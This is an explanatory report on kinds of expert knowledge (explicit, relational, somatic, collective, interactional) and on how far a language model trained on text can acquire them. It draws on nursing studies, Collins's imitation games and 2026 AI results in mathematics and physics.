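# Which kinds of expert knowledge a text-trained model can and cannot acquire

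## What kinds of knowledge does an expert have, and what does a model learn from?

Expertise is the knowledge and skill that allow a person to do specialised work, or to discuss and judge that work as a specialist would. Some of it is in textbooks, but since the middle of the twentieth century philosophers and sociologists have argued that much of it is not, and that people learn the rest through practice and years spent among experts. This argument gained practical importance with large language models, computer programs that learn mostly from text and then answer questions and give advice, often in the voice of a doctor or an engineer. Such a program might lack any knowledge that doctors have never stated in writing, or it might still acquire that knowledge, because text can convey more than its writer intended.

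The most detailed account of what might be missing comes from Harry Collins, a British sociologist who started out by studying how physicists learned to build a new kind of laser, and who has done much of his later work with Robert Evans at Cardiff University. Collins sorts knowledge by why it has stayed unwritten, and his categories lead to predictions about machines. These predictions are hypotheses, because categories that describe people well may not limit a program that learns in another way. But they are specific enough that a test could show them to be wrong, unlike explanations that appeal only to "intuition" or "experience".

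### A nurse's knowledge, sorted

A nurse who looks after premature babies in a neonatal intensive care unit knows how much of a common antibiotic to give per kilogram of body weight, and the normal range for a newborn's heart rate. This is explicit knowledge, which is knowledge that someone has put into words, formulas or diagrams that others can use. To use it, they must be able to interpret it. Collins insists in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that marks on paper mean nothing until somebody interprets them. A dosing table is no use to a reader who has never met the unit "mg/kg".

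Tacit knowledge is what people use but have not stated or cannot state. The nurse has plenty of it. One danger on the unit is necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection in which part of the bowel dies. In the early 1990s it killed 20 to 40 per cent of the babies who developed it. The early signs are vague, and most babies on the unit show some of them at some point. For *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) interviewed 19 neonatal nurses from three hospitals for up to two hours each. Each nurse recalled a case in which a suspicion of the disease had proved right, and then cases of false alarm or missed signs. The interviewers built a timeline of the case and asked what the nurse had noticed and thought at each point.

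Nursing textbooks at the time didn't separate early signs from late ones and mostly listed abdominal signs. The nurses worked from a pattern in which one or two early gut signs, such as a growing waist measurement, made them watchful. When two or more of those appeared together with signs of infection, such as a change of colour or more frequent pauses in breathing, they usually called a doctor or the charge nurse to have the feeds stopped. They treated a hard or discoloured abdomen as an emergency. Militello made this pattern explicit by writing it down.

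Before the interviews, the nurses had what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could state but have not, because of secrecy, oversight or habit. For example, the owner of a front door that opens only if you lift the handle while turning the key may forget to mention this to a guest. Collins adds that the person who knows often does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Militello's study is a good demonstration that interviews can bring out such knowledge, but it did not test whether nurses who read the pattern catch the disease sooner. It also found few differences between the veterans and the five less experienced nurses. Either two years on a ward is enough to learn the pattern, as Militello suspected, or the interviews did not bring out whatever sets the veterans apart.

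The written pattern also includes the "look of the baby" as a sign of infection, but a student who reads that phrase still has to learn what the look is.

Another obstacle is that some skills depend partly on touch, such as putting a cannula, a thin plastic tube, into a vein. Ravik and Bjørk (2023), in *Influence of simulation and clinical settings on peripheral vein cannulation skill learning*, followed nine Norwegian nursing students who practised on latex arms or on each other, and then on hospital patients. The latex needed one hard push, whereas human skin and veins needed very little force, applied in stages. One student who had expected some resistance found that the needle had already gone through the far side of the vein. Supervised by registered nurses, the students failed at 49 of 81 attempts on patients. Not knowing how the needle should feel was plainly one cause, but not the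 only one, because sick people's veins are thin and roll about, and qualified nurses miss them too.

Somatic tacit knowledge, such as balance or touch, is held by the trained body; the usual example is staying upright on a bicycle. It is tacit because the hand adjusts to what it feels faster than anyone can consult an instruction. Collins thinks science can in principle describe it explicitly, and that work has begun for cannulation, the insertion of a needle or tube into a blood vessel. *Simulator-Based Metrics for Quantifying Vascular Palpation Skill for Cannulation* presents a simulator that measures how well people find and assess a vessel by feel. It describes how clinicians locate the vessel by the vibration of flowing blood and judge its depth and diameter by touch, though a student could read that description and still miss the vein.

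Kim and Oh (2016), in *Assimilating to Hierarchical Culture*, interviewed 15 Korean nurses about communication at work. Newcomers had to learn the "unspoken rules" of their ward, such as what they could say to a senior colleague and what they must have finished before handing over a shift. They learned these rules mainly by breaking them and facing strong disapproval, or by seeing this happen to someone else. How strictly a rule applied could depend on which senior nurse was on duty and on her mood.

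Collective tacit knowledge is held by a community, and Collins argues that a person can acquire it only by taking part in the community's life. An everyday example is knowing how close to stand to a stranger in a lift. The community decides what counts as right and keeps revising it, so no list of rules can settle how they apply to the next case. Collins says that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but adds that this is not a prophecy. The Korean study only partly supports the idea. Its nurses described many of the unspoken rules to the interviewers quite well, which makes those rules relational rather than collective. The sense of when a rule can be bent, and for whom, fits Collins's collective category better.

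The social theorist Stephen Turner does not accept that communities hold knowledge. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, he objects that Collins mistakes a logical requirement for a fact about groups. Mutual understanding may seem to need shared presuppositions, but it does not follow that a group really possesses them. Turner would explain the same competence socially, without attributing knowledge to a collective. If Turner is right, a learner, including a machine, needs enough of the right kind of contact, and belonging to a community is not a separate requirement.

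The three kinds feel alike to the person who has them, and Collins stresses that they usually occur together. A nurse's hunch that a patient is getting worse is one example. In *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (2015), Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of such hunches among nurses on general adult wards. They collected 170 descriptions of what had prompted the worry and reduced them to 37 signs, such as noisy breathing, agitation and a look in the eyes, which they grouped under ten headings. Nurses could therefore put much of their "intuition" into words. Yet one of the ten headings is "knowing without a rationale", and it appears in 11 of the 18 studies. A gut feeling of that sort might be relational (nobody ever asked the right question), somatic, or based on a sense of how a person normally behaves in company, and the heading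 does not distinguish between these.

### What Polanyi claimed and what Collins changed

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot tell how they do it. The philosopher Tim Thornton points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013) that the slogan leaves a lot open, for instance whether people could tell such knowledge bit by bit, though not all at once, or could never tell it.

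In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins tries to close that gap by asking what stops knowledge from being made explicit. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, reads Polanyi as saying that tacit knowledge originates in the body. The physician Stephen Henry, reviewing Collins's book for the journal of the Polanyi Society, notes that Polanyi preferred to write of tacit *knowing*, because he wanted to explain how a person solves a problem or makes a discovery. Collins is interested in how knowledge passes, or fails to pass, between people, so he gives bodily skills no special place. A skilled typist slows down when thinking about the keys, but Collins takes this as a fact about human beings, not about typing, since a machine could type quickly from explicit rules. In his account, relational knowledge resists being made explicit weakly, somatic (bodily) knowledge moderately, and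 collective knowledge strongly, so the main barrier is in society rather than the body.

Collins counts building a machine that does a task as one way of making the knowledge explicit. Thornton thinks this confuses the task with the knowledge of the person doing it, because it implies that the typist's knowledge becomes less tacit when someone builds a machine the typist may never have heard of. The same problem arises with Polanyi's own example, face recognition. Phones can now recognise their owners' faces, so by Collins's test the knowledge is explicit, but people still cannot say how they recognise anyone.

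A language model's successes and failures both need careful interpretation. If a model spots a dangerous pattern in a patient's chart, its success shows that the task can be done in some way from the material it had, but not that the material contained what a nurse knows or that the model reached its answer as a nurse would.

In the same issue of the Polanyi Society journal, Charles Lowney objects instead that Collins draws too sharp a line between the skill of a boxer or a master craftsman and the fluency of someone at ease in a new social setting. Collins replied that the categories apply to pieces of knowledge, and that one craftsman will have all three kinds. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but it cannot judge how far a loaf may vary, because that depends on what people accept.

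### Kinds of expertise and kinds of action

Collins and Evans also classify expertise by what a person can do with it. The most basic kind is ubiquitous expertise, which nearly everyone in a society acquires. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) gives the examples of speaking the native language fluently and knowing what the society counts as clean or dirty. Children acquire most of this expertise at home, long before any of them learns specialist knowledge, such as what "sterile" means in nursing.

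Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a specialism, with or without the ability to practise it. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a specialism and add to it. The neonatal nurse has both, while an administrator who has sat in on the unit's meetings for ten years may have only the language. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, reserve the term "special interactional experts" for people in the administrator's position, and their examples include specialist journalists and sports coaches who never played. Collins became one by spending years among gravitational-wave physicists. He passed as a physicist in an imitation game, in which a judge from a group tries to tell a real member from a pretender.

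Collins and Evans set a high standard for fluency in a science. They warn that a clear popular account leaves readers feeling that they understand the science when they could not keep up their end of an argument with a specialist. Fluency comes from long immersion in conversation, and it brings an understanding of the practice but not the ability to perform it. Meta-expertise is a separate ability to judge experts and their claims. A nurse uses it to decide whom to believe when two doctors disagree about a baby.

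Actions can also be divided into mimeomorphic and polimorphic ones. A mimeomorphic action can be reproduced by repeating the same movement. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the salute as their example. In a polimorphic action, such as a greeting, the movements have to change with the social context. A hug that suits an old friend would strike a stranger as a joke or a threat. Movements that vary for other reasons do not make an action polimorphic. When someone puts in a cannula, the differences between patients' veins are anatomical. The social part is dealing with a frightened patient, and one of the Norwegian students complained that the latex arm had no face to look at. A device with no grasp of society can carry out a mimeomorphic action by copying the movement, but it cannot greet people this way because a greeting has no fixed movement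 to copy.

### What a model learns from

In the 1980s, programmers tried to make computers reason like specialists by interviewing specialists and typing in the rules they heard. The technique behind Militello's interviews comes from this tradition of "knowledge engineering". A language model gets its knowledge differently, in stages.

A model's training begins with predicting text. A program splits an enormous body of writing into words and pieces of words, called tokens. The model, a very large set of adjustable numbers, reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is zero if that probability was one, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program adjusts the numbers slightly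 to lower the penalty, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens.

A model must encode something about hospitals in its parameters to complete "The baby's abdomen was hard and discoloured, so the nurse called the" with most of the probability on "doctor" and very little on "plumber", though no one enters a rule. Its training text includes much more than textbooks. Case reports and arguments between nurses on internet forums record decisions whose reasons nobody spelled out. A model that gets better at predicting this text may pick up regularities that the writers never stated, but experiments are needed to determine how much it picks up.

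Collins and Thorne still give a reason to expect gaps. Scientists decide what to take seriously largely through conversation within closed groups. Collins and Thorne count emails between people who already know each other as part of that conversation. Only some of it is ever published, so a model that builds on the written record would be weakest in the newest parts of a field.

In post-training, the next stage, experts write good answers for the model to imitate. Raters also compare two of the model's answers and mark the better one, and further training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. The model also attempts problems that a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or software that must pass tests, and the training reinforces whatever worked. Collins describes the human side of this process as socialising the model retrospectively, after it has acquired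 language, whereas a child gets its moral grounding along with its first words. Ratings are especially relevant here because a nurse who marks one answer as better than another passes on a judgement without stating any rule behind it.

Many systems also fetch documents when someone asks a question. A search program finds relevant pages and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model's numbers don't change. The search can supply a hospital's own feeding protocol or a paper from last week, provided someone has written it and the system can reach it.

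The leading models of 2026 learn from images, sound and a great deal of scored practice as well as text. In this report, a "text-trained model" is a language model considered only for what it learned from written material. If a product can identify a rash from a photograph, that is little evidence of what a model can learn from prose. A product may also have learned from pictures or practice what the written record leaves out.

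What a language model can do itself is easily confused with what it can help a person do. A model cannot put a cannula into a vein on its own, but its explanation might improve a student's next attempt, because the student can perform the movements and a supervisor may be there to correct the angle. Conversely, a model might detect the early signs of bowel disease in a baby's chart more reliably than the nurse, without making the nurse any better at seeing them in the next baby.

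## Can someone talk like an expert without being able to do the work?

The administrator who sat in on the neonatal unit's meetings has never put a cannula into a baby. She may still follow an argument about when to stop a baby's feeds, and sometimes spot the weak point in it. Collins believes that people like her can understand the work as well as those who do it, if they spend long enough talking with them. Many philosophers have held instead that nobody understands a practice without taking part in it. If Collins is right, a program that learns only from language might understand more about nursing than its inability to do the work would suggest.

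### What talk can teach

Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, placed interactional expertise between explicit knowledge and physical skill. Speaking is a skill that people acquire by living among speakers, and it involves many things nobody has spelled out. Someone who learns to talk as nurses do therefore learns a good deal more than what is in nursing textbooks. Collins thinks philosophers overlooked interactional expertise because they treated language as a set of statements.

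Collins's best argument concerns the division of labour. A physicist who designs mirror suspensions for a gravitational-wave detector doesn't also write the software that searches the data. Each specialist masters one or two jobs, and they coordinate their work by talking. Most of what any of them understands about the field therefore concerns work they have never done. An outsider who joins the conversation for long enough lacks only the skills of the one job that a newcomer would learn. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, applies the same reasoning to project managers and peer reviewers. He also watched committees at the US National Science Foundation make technical decisions by discussing the results of other people's calculations and experiments, without doing any themselves.

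The gap in the argument is that every physicist on the project has done *some* physics, such as solving equations as a student or lining up a laser. That experience, which an administrator or a sociologist lacks, may help them understand a colleague's quite different job.

In 2007 Collins and Evans developed the idea into a claim bold enough to challenge, the strong interactional hypothesis. It holds that someone who has learned only a field's language can, in principle, become indistinguishable from a full practitioner in any test that uses language alone. For example, a person blind and in a wheelchair from birth could come to understand tennis as well as a lifelong player, just by talking with tennis players. Collins and Evans admit they did not really believe this. They began testing blind people to find where the hypothesis failed, and were surprised when it didn't.

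The hypothesis is hard to test fairly. A defender can say that someone who failed hadn't had enough conversation, and a critic can say that someone who passed must have learned something by watching or doing. Collins and Evans acknowledge both problems.

Collins and Evans say an individual can learn a field's language without practising it, but a whole community can't keep the language going that way. If all the tennis players stopped playing, the people who only talk about tennis would soon have nothing to discuss. Collins and Evans call this kind of expertise "parasitical", and American Scientist used the same word in its review of their book.

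### An argument and two tests

The main human example is Collins himself, who first interviewed gravitational wave physicists in 1972. Gravitational waves are ripples in space, which physicists detect by bouncing laser light between distant mirrors and measuring tiny changes in the distance. From the mid-1990s, Collins spent about ten years going to nearly all the physicists' conferences and talking physics with them over coffee and dinner. He could not do their calculations or help build anything.

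In 2000 Collins had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already brought unwanted noise down to the level the big detectors needed, and that their longer arms would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with "power recycling", which builds up more light inside the instrument. It had not, although the big detectors would need it. Collins then asked whether some noise could appear only with power recycling. Barish agreed that it could, but called this "technical noise", which takes hard work to remove but poses no fundamental obstacle.

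Collins and Evans invite readers to guess Collins's question before they read it. Thinking of that question in the middle of an argument is better evidence of understanding than answering a set question well, though Collins was building on the objections of a disaffected LIGO scientist. He never claimed that the exchange gave him a say in the project. Unlike Collins, Barish had to act on his judgement and answer for it.

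Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes a more formal trial. One gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and a second physicist from the field and Collins each answered them by email through a go-between who hid their identities. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven said they could not tell which set was his, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist.

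Collins could hardly have done better, but the rules helped him. The organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Nobody asked anything personal, such as who had supervised his doctorate. The test therefore shows that Collins could hold his own in the part of physics that people conduct in words. He argues that this part is larger than outsiders think. In a separate study, summarised on Cardiff University's *Publications* page, he asked physicists how closely they had followed the mathematics in the last paper they read. He concluded that a physicist can understand a good deal without it.

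By 2015 Collins was going to about one meeting a year, and he took a second test to see how much expertise he had lost. B. S. Sathyaprakash, a physicist at Cardiff, set eight new questions. This time, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the gravitational-wave physicists' department also answered, as did two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Markers gave each answer between one and four points, so the maximum was 32.

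| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists who knew the work | Marks from two other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and well above physicists outside the specialty. Those physicists knew something about the subject, and the best of them had learned about it from seminars, papers read for review committees and popular articles. But as a group they scored only two points more than the social scientists. The two social scientists with no background in the subject gave everybody nearly the same marks, which suggests that readers who don't know a field can't tell from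 people's answers who does.

The numbers are tiny, and one later result doesn't fit. Collins asked two physicists from another university who didn't specialize in gravitational waves to mark the same answers. One gave nearly random marks, but the other gave the specialists 25 and Collins 19, a wider gap than in the specialists' own marking. Collins suspects that this marker was responding to style.

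Collins made a mistake in marking one question, which asked why a future detector should go underground. He thought the main reason was wind, which moves air about and so changes the gravitational pull on the mirrors. Physicists had believed this ten years earlier but had since found that tiny ripples in the ground were the bigger problem, so he marked them down for correct answers. Collins takes this as a good example of what happens to interactional expertise without regular contact. Yet he shows the change of view by quoting two published reviews, from 2000 and 2011. Reading the 2011 review would have corrected him, though he had no reason to look up something he thought he knew.

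### Why the colour-blind pass and the sighted do not

The case of one unusually persistent sociologist can't show that immersion in talk makes the difference, but games with groups of people come closer to showing it. In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) had colour-blind players pretend to see colours normally, and players without perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it, pretend to have it. According to Cardiff University, judges could not tell the colour-blind players from people with normal colour vision, but the players without perfect pitch failed to pass as having it.

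Both groups were talking about an experience they had never had, but the colour-blind people had grown up hearing others talk about red jumpers and green lights. Most people rarely meet anyone with perfect pitch, let alone hear several of them discuss it.

The Cardiff researchers then had blind players pretend to be sighted before sighted judges, and sighted players pretend to be blind before blind judges. Blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, but few sighted people spend much time listening to blind people. Collins reports that, in small groups, the blind players had a success rate of 86 per cent and the sighted players 13 per cent.

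The sighted players did much worse, which is the opposite of what we would expect if understanding came mainly from bodily experience. A sighted person can close their eyes and get some idea of what it is like to cross a room without seeing, but someone blind from birth has no similar way to experience sight.

In *The Modified Imitation Game* (2021), Arsal, Suss and colleagues tested the result more strictly and confirmed only half of it. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe, step by step, how they would cross a busy junction, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. They then showed the transcripts, one at a time, to 46 blind judges, 136 sighted judges with little contact with blind people, and 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get about.

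The pretenders knew quite a lot. A blind person pretending to be sighted described making eye contact with a driver who was turning right, and a sighted person pretending to be blind described listening for the beeps of the crossing signal. But a blind person who wasn't pretending explained that cars going straight in the nearest lane shield pedestrians from cars turning left, which is harder for a sighted person to think of by shutting their eyes for a minute.

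To score the judges, Arsal and colleagues used a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the proportion of genuine accounts that a judge accepts as genuine, and F is the proportion of false accounts that the judge accepts as genuine. The function z converts each proportion into a position on the normal curve. A judge who guesses scores zero. A judge who favours neither answer is right about 68 per cent of the time with a score of 0.94, and about 63 per cent of the time with a score of 0.67.

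Blind judges scored 0.94 at telling blind speakers from sighted pretenders, as the Cardiff theory predicts. Sighted judges scored 0.67 at telling sighted speakers from blind pretenders, but the theory predicted a score near zero. The blind judges scored higher than the sighted judges, as expected, though the margins of error overlap. The blind pretenders fooled only other blind people, who scored 0.24 at telling them from sighted speakers, too close to zero to rule out guessing.

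The specialists' results also fit the theory poorly. The specialists had worked with blind people for 13 years on average, yet they were not reliably better than the other sighted judges at spotting a sighted pretender. Perhaps teaching a blind person to cross a road involves less listening than it seems to. Arsal and colleagues did not ask the specialists to pretend to be blind, which would have tested their fluency more directly.

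This study also warrants caution. The genuine blind accounts were nearly twice as long as the sighted imitations, so judges may have spotted some pretenders by length alone. Length can't explain how sighted judges caught the blind pretenders, because those accounts differed little in length. The judges also couldn't ask follow-up questions, which should have made pretending easier. The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. Arsal and colleagues had thousands of separate judgements, so they could detect a slight difference that wouldn't show up in a small game. Blind people may pass as sighted much of the time but not perfectly, which would support the value of immersion and still count against the strong interactional hypothesis.

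### How much body a speaker needs

The theory began as a reply to an argument about computers. In 1967 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers would need bodies to be intelligent, because people understand the world by moving about in it. A chair, for instance, makes sense to creatures whose knees bend so that they can sit. Douglas Lenat, an artificial intelligence researcher, answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been severely disabled from birth and could hardly use her body, yet she spoke fluently.

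Collins thought each of them was right about something different. The social embodiment thesis says that a community's language depends on the bodies of its members, so lions that could talk would have no word for a chair. Collins rejected the individual embodiment thesis, which says that each speaker also needs a matching body. A lion cub that could talk, raised among people, would learn to recognise chairs and discuss them, although it could never sit on one comfortably. In the same way, Madeleine had learned about standing and walking from people who could do both.

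If human bodies have already shaped a language, a newcomer can benefit from that through the language without repeating the bodily experience, so a learner without a body is possible in principle. Collins therefore agreed with Lenat about the body, but he still thought computers could not be intelligent, because they had no way to become members of a society.

Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger objected that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, and that it gave her a place in the world from which to learn what words meant. In an exchange published in 2007 and summarised by Cardiff University, Selinger challenged Collins to explain how something with no body could become fluent in any language. Collins answered that even if a speaker needs some body, Madeleine's case shows how minimal it can be.

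Collins later suggested limiting the theory to people who lose an ability early in life. Children who grow up without human company never learn to speak fluently, apparently because part of the brain fails to develop in time, and some disabilities present from birth might have a similar effect. This limit would make the street-crossing study weaker evidence against the theory, because seven of its eight blind speakers had been blind from birth. But it fits poorly with his own best evidence, since the colour-blind people passed and most colour-blind people are born colour-blind.

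Dreyfus went further than Selinger and held that only a virtuoso at a practice can understand it. After Dreyfus died in 2017, Collins returned to the dispute and distinguished three meanings of "practice". Roger Federer practises tennis when he plays a match and, in another sense, when he trains. In the third sense, tennis itself is a practice, and a fluent speaker who has never held a racket may understand it, which Dreyfus thought impossible. Collins replied that if Dreyfus were right, no complicated project could work, because colleagues would never understand one another's jobs. He added that speaking is something people do and must train for, so even someone who only talks has one practice. He left open whether managing a project counts as doing the work or understanding it.

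Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former student of Collins and Evans, raised a more practical objection. He studied three interpreters who had spent more than 30 years helping a Japanese steel company pass its technology to a Brazilian one. They had to be fluent in the language of steelmaking, but they had learned it near the furnaces while the work went on around them. Ribeiro called this "physical contiguity" and said it undoubtedly made learning easier. He later found that people with more practical immersion understood more, and with Francisco Lima he argued that Collins had undervalued practice.

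Collins and Evans reply that anyone would expect this finding. People who are closer to the work also hear more talk about it, so the talk might explain the whole finding. Collins answered Ribeiro and Lima that they were trying to restore the old ideas about practice that his theory had replaced. The point about talk is fair, but it also weakens Collins's own case, because he visited the laboratories and saw the detectors. If closeness to the work and conversation about it nearly always go together, his success doesn't show that conversation alone was enough.

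### Does a language model have interactional expertise?

A text-trained model comes closer than any human being to a learner with nothing but language. In 2016 Collins called fluent speech by computers "a distant dream", but computers have since achieved it. In tests where people questioned one hidden partner at a time, they did no better than chance at deciding whether GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, was human. This answers Selinger's challenge, at least for everyday language, because it shows that a system with no body can become fluent by learning from people who have bodies. Someone who shares Selinger's view could say that this fluency is borrowed, but Collins says much the same about Madeleine's.

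We lack direct evidence of how fluent language models are in a specialism. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an imitation game in which specialists question a model about their own field and try to tell it from a colleague. The ordinary Turing test is a poor substitute because judges from outside a field may give an expert and a well-read amateur the same score, as the marks from 2015 suggest.

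Collins's categories would put the model below the interactional expert. He calls what a person learns from reading professional journals, without joining the specialists' conversation, "primary source knowledge". In an example from the sociologist Martin Weinel, listed by Cardiff University, Thabo Mbeki read scientific papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT while he was president of South Africa. He then kept the drug out of the public programme for preventing mothers from passing HIV to their babies. Most specialists accepted that AZT worked and knew that only a small minority of scientists rejected the evidence. Mbeki had read the papers but gave that minority far too much weight.

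A model is trained on much more than Mbeki read, however. Its training text may include the dissenting papers along with the replies to them, later reviews and years of forum arguments. Collins has written that learners can absorb practical understanding from how words, and silences, relate to one another in a field's language, without anyone explaining it. He was writing about conversation, but his description comes close to what happens when a model learns to predict text. Collins and his colleagues have used fringe physics to study a separate question, whether a model also learns which respectable-looking papers specialists ignore.

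The bigger difference may be that when Collins made a bad argument, a physicist could tell him why it was bad, and he could try again. Predicting text teaches a model what the writer put next, but not whether its own arguments would survive an objection. Post-training is closer to conversation because people judge the model's own answers. But those people may not belong to the small group whose approval Collins had to earn, and they rarely argue with the model over many years, as physicists did with Collins for ten.

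Whether a text-trained model has interactional expertise depends partly on how the term is defined. In 2002 Collins and Evans described it as enough expertise "to interact interestingly with participants" and carry out a sociological study. A good model would already meet the first part. When other scholars tried to revive this looser definition, Collins and Evans objected that it would include anyone with strong views and some reading, such as parents who blamed a vaccine for their child's autism. They now say that the definition must involve learning through contact with the expert community. By that definition, a text-trained model lacks interactional expertise no matter what it can say, and the label doesn't help a user predict where its answers will be wrong.

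The more useful claim is that even extensive reading leaves faults that a specialist can find by asking questions. A panel of gravitational-wave physicists could test this with new questions, since Collins has published the old ones. The panel should be free to follow up on answers, as Collins did with Barish, and to ask about changes of mind too recent to have reached print. An editor would have to remove the model's habits of style. The test should also allow mathematics, because the old ban hid Collins's weakness in it and a current model is probably strong at it. If the physicists marked the model as they marked Collins in 2015, contact with the community would look much less necessary than he believes. If it scored about as well as astronomers outside the field, that would suggest he is right about the limits of reading.

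## Can a text-trained model do expert work, or only talk about it?

Collins answered questions about gravitational waves nearly as well as the physicists did, but he could not do their calculations or help build a detector. His theory predicts this because people gain contributory expertise, the ability to do a specialism's work, by practising the specialism rather than talking about it. By the same reasoning, a program that learns from text should become fluent in mathematics or physics but contribute nothing new to either.

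Collins and Thorne make a similar claim about current models. They think models have reached PhD level in reviewing literature but not in original thought. They also expect a model to fail when asked a new kind of question that the written record doesn't discuss. *Synthese* accepted their paper in February 2026, and by the end of that November, AI systems had settled mathematical questions that specialists had worked on for decades.

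### An exception for settled sciences

Collins and Thorne accept that machines can contribute in a few fields. In most research, scientists disagree about methods and about which assumptions to trust, but in some sciences, such as molecular biology, this disagreement has almost disappeared. Collins and Thorne call these sciences "hypernormal", after the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term "normal science" for the ordinary research between scientific revolutions.

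In a hypernormal science, everyone who finishes a PhD shares the same assumptions and procedures. Progress consists of solving many set puzzles, and only time and resources limit it. Researchers don't need much creativity, and they don't have to persuade their colleagues. A laboratory can hand this kind of work to an industrial partner or a computer. Some machines master games with fixed rules by practising far more than any person could, and Collins and Thorne see no reason why machines of this kind should not contribute to such a science.

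They also warn against supposing that all science is heading this way, because new and unsettled ideas keep arriving.

### Two proofs

A square table of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below has determinant *ad* − *bc* and permanent *ad* + *bc*. For a table with *n* rows, both quantities are sums with one term for every way of picking one entry from each row and each column. When *n* is 20, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes roughly *n*³ steps. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, which is now known as the VP ≠ VNP conjecture.

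On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI proof that Valiant was right, and OpenAI released another later the same day. Anthropic's proof shows that any calculation of the permanent by additions and multiplications needs at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) of them, for some constant *c* above zero. No polynomial number of steps is enough, because *n*^*k* equals 2^(*k* log *n*), and *c*(log *n*)^(4/3) eventually exceeds *k* log *n* for any *k*.

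Both proofs have versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how the proofs work in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), and considers this kind of checking a much higher standard than journals normally demand. Each proof compresses the problem in a far from obvious way, then finishes with diagonalization, a very old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list.

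A day later OpenAI settled another old question, how fast two such tables can be multiplied. The school method takes about *n*³ steps. Volker Strassen found a faster one in the late 1960s, and theorists had since been trying to find the lowest possible exponent. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. He had never expected proving that the exponent was above 2 to be much easier than resolving P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

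Aaronson had underestimated how fast this would happen. In September 2025, he wrote that AI could help an expert who was stuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Fifty calculations in physics

Famous problems are a small part of what experts do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests more ordinary work with 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert in the right area could solve a typical one in about a day. Every answer is a number or a set of numbers, so a program can mark it, and nobody could get it right by guessing.

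One problem required a calculation about black holes in a four-dimensional spacetime, similar to one in a published paper that used five dimensions. The solver had to work out what the terse question meant, adapt the equations and write a program to solve them numerically, taking care at points where they break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to do this.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without human hints but with web search and programming tools, got 49 of the 50 problems right at an average cost of less than three dollars each. Chandra and colleagues ran each system only once, so a repeat might give a slightly different score. At first they thought Astra had made several more mistakes, but when they checked with the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions and Astra's answers were correct. The one problem it failed, which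 no other system solved either, required working backwards from a curve to its equation and interpreting the question a little loosely.

These results contradict the prediction that a model can only talk about expert work. A correct proof of an open conjecture, or a calculation that exposes an error in a specialist's notes, contributes to its field whoever or whatever produced it. More human writing cannot explain a proof that no human had written, yet Collins and Thorne argue that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people have written more for them to absorb. They don't deny that better training helps too.

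### How a model gets practice

Collins's own theory suggests an explanation, because these models have done more than read. In post-training they also practise.

A published proof records the argument that worked and leaves out the weeks its author spent on arguments that didn't. A model that learns to predict such proofs doesn't find out whether its own steps would have led to a proof. Post-training on scored problems can supply this feedback. In one common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and a program compares each score with the average. Suppose one attempt in eight succeeds and scores 1, while the rest score 0, so the average is 1/8. Training then makes the steps of the successful attempt more likely, in proportion to the difference of 7/8, and the steps of each failed attempt less likely, in proportion to 1/8. Over many problems, this gives the model something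 like an apprentice's experience of trying things and seeing them fail.

A text-trained model can do expert work when the finished product is made of symbols, such as a proof, a calculation or a program. For a physical task such as inserting a cannula, it can only write a description of the procedure, even if that description is correct.

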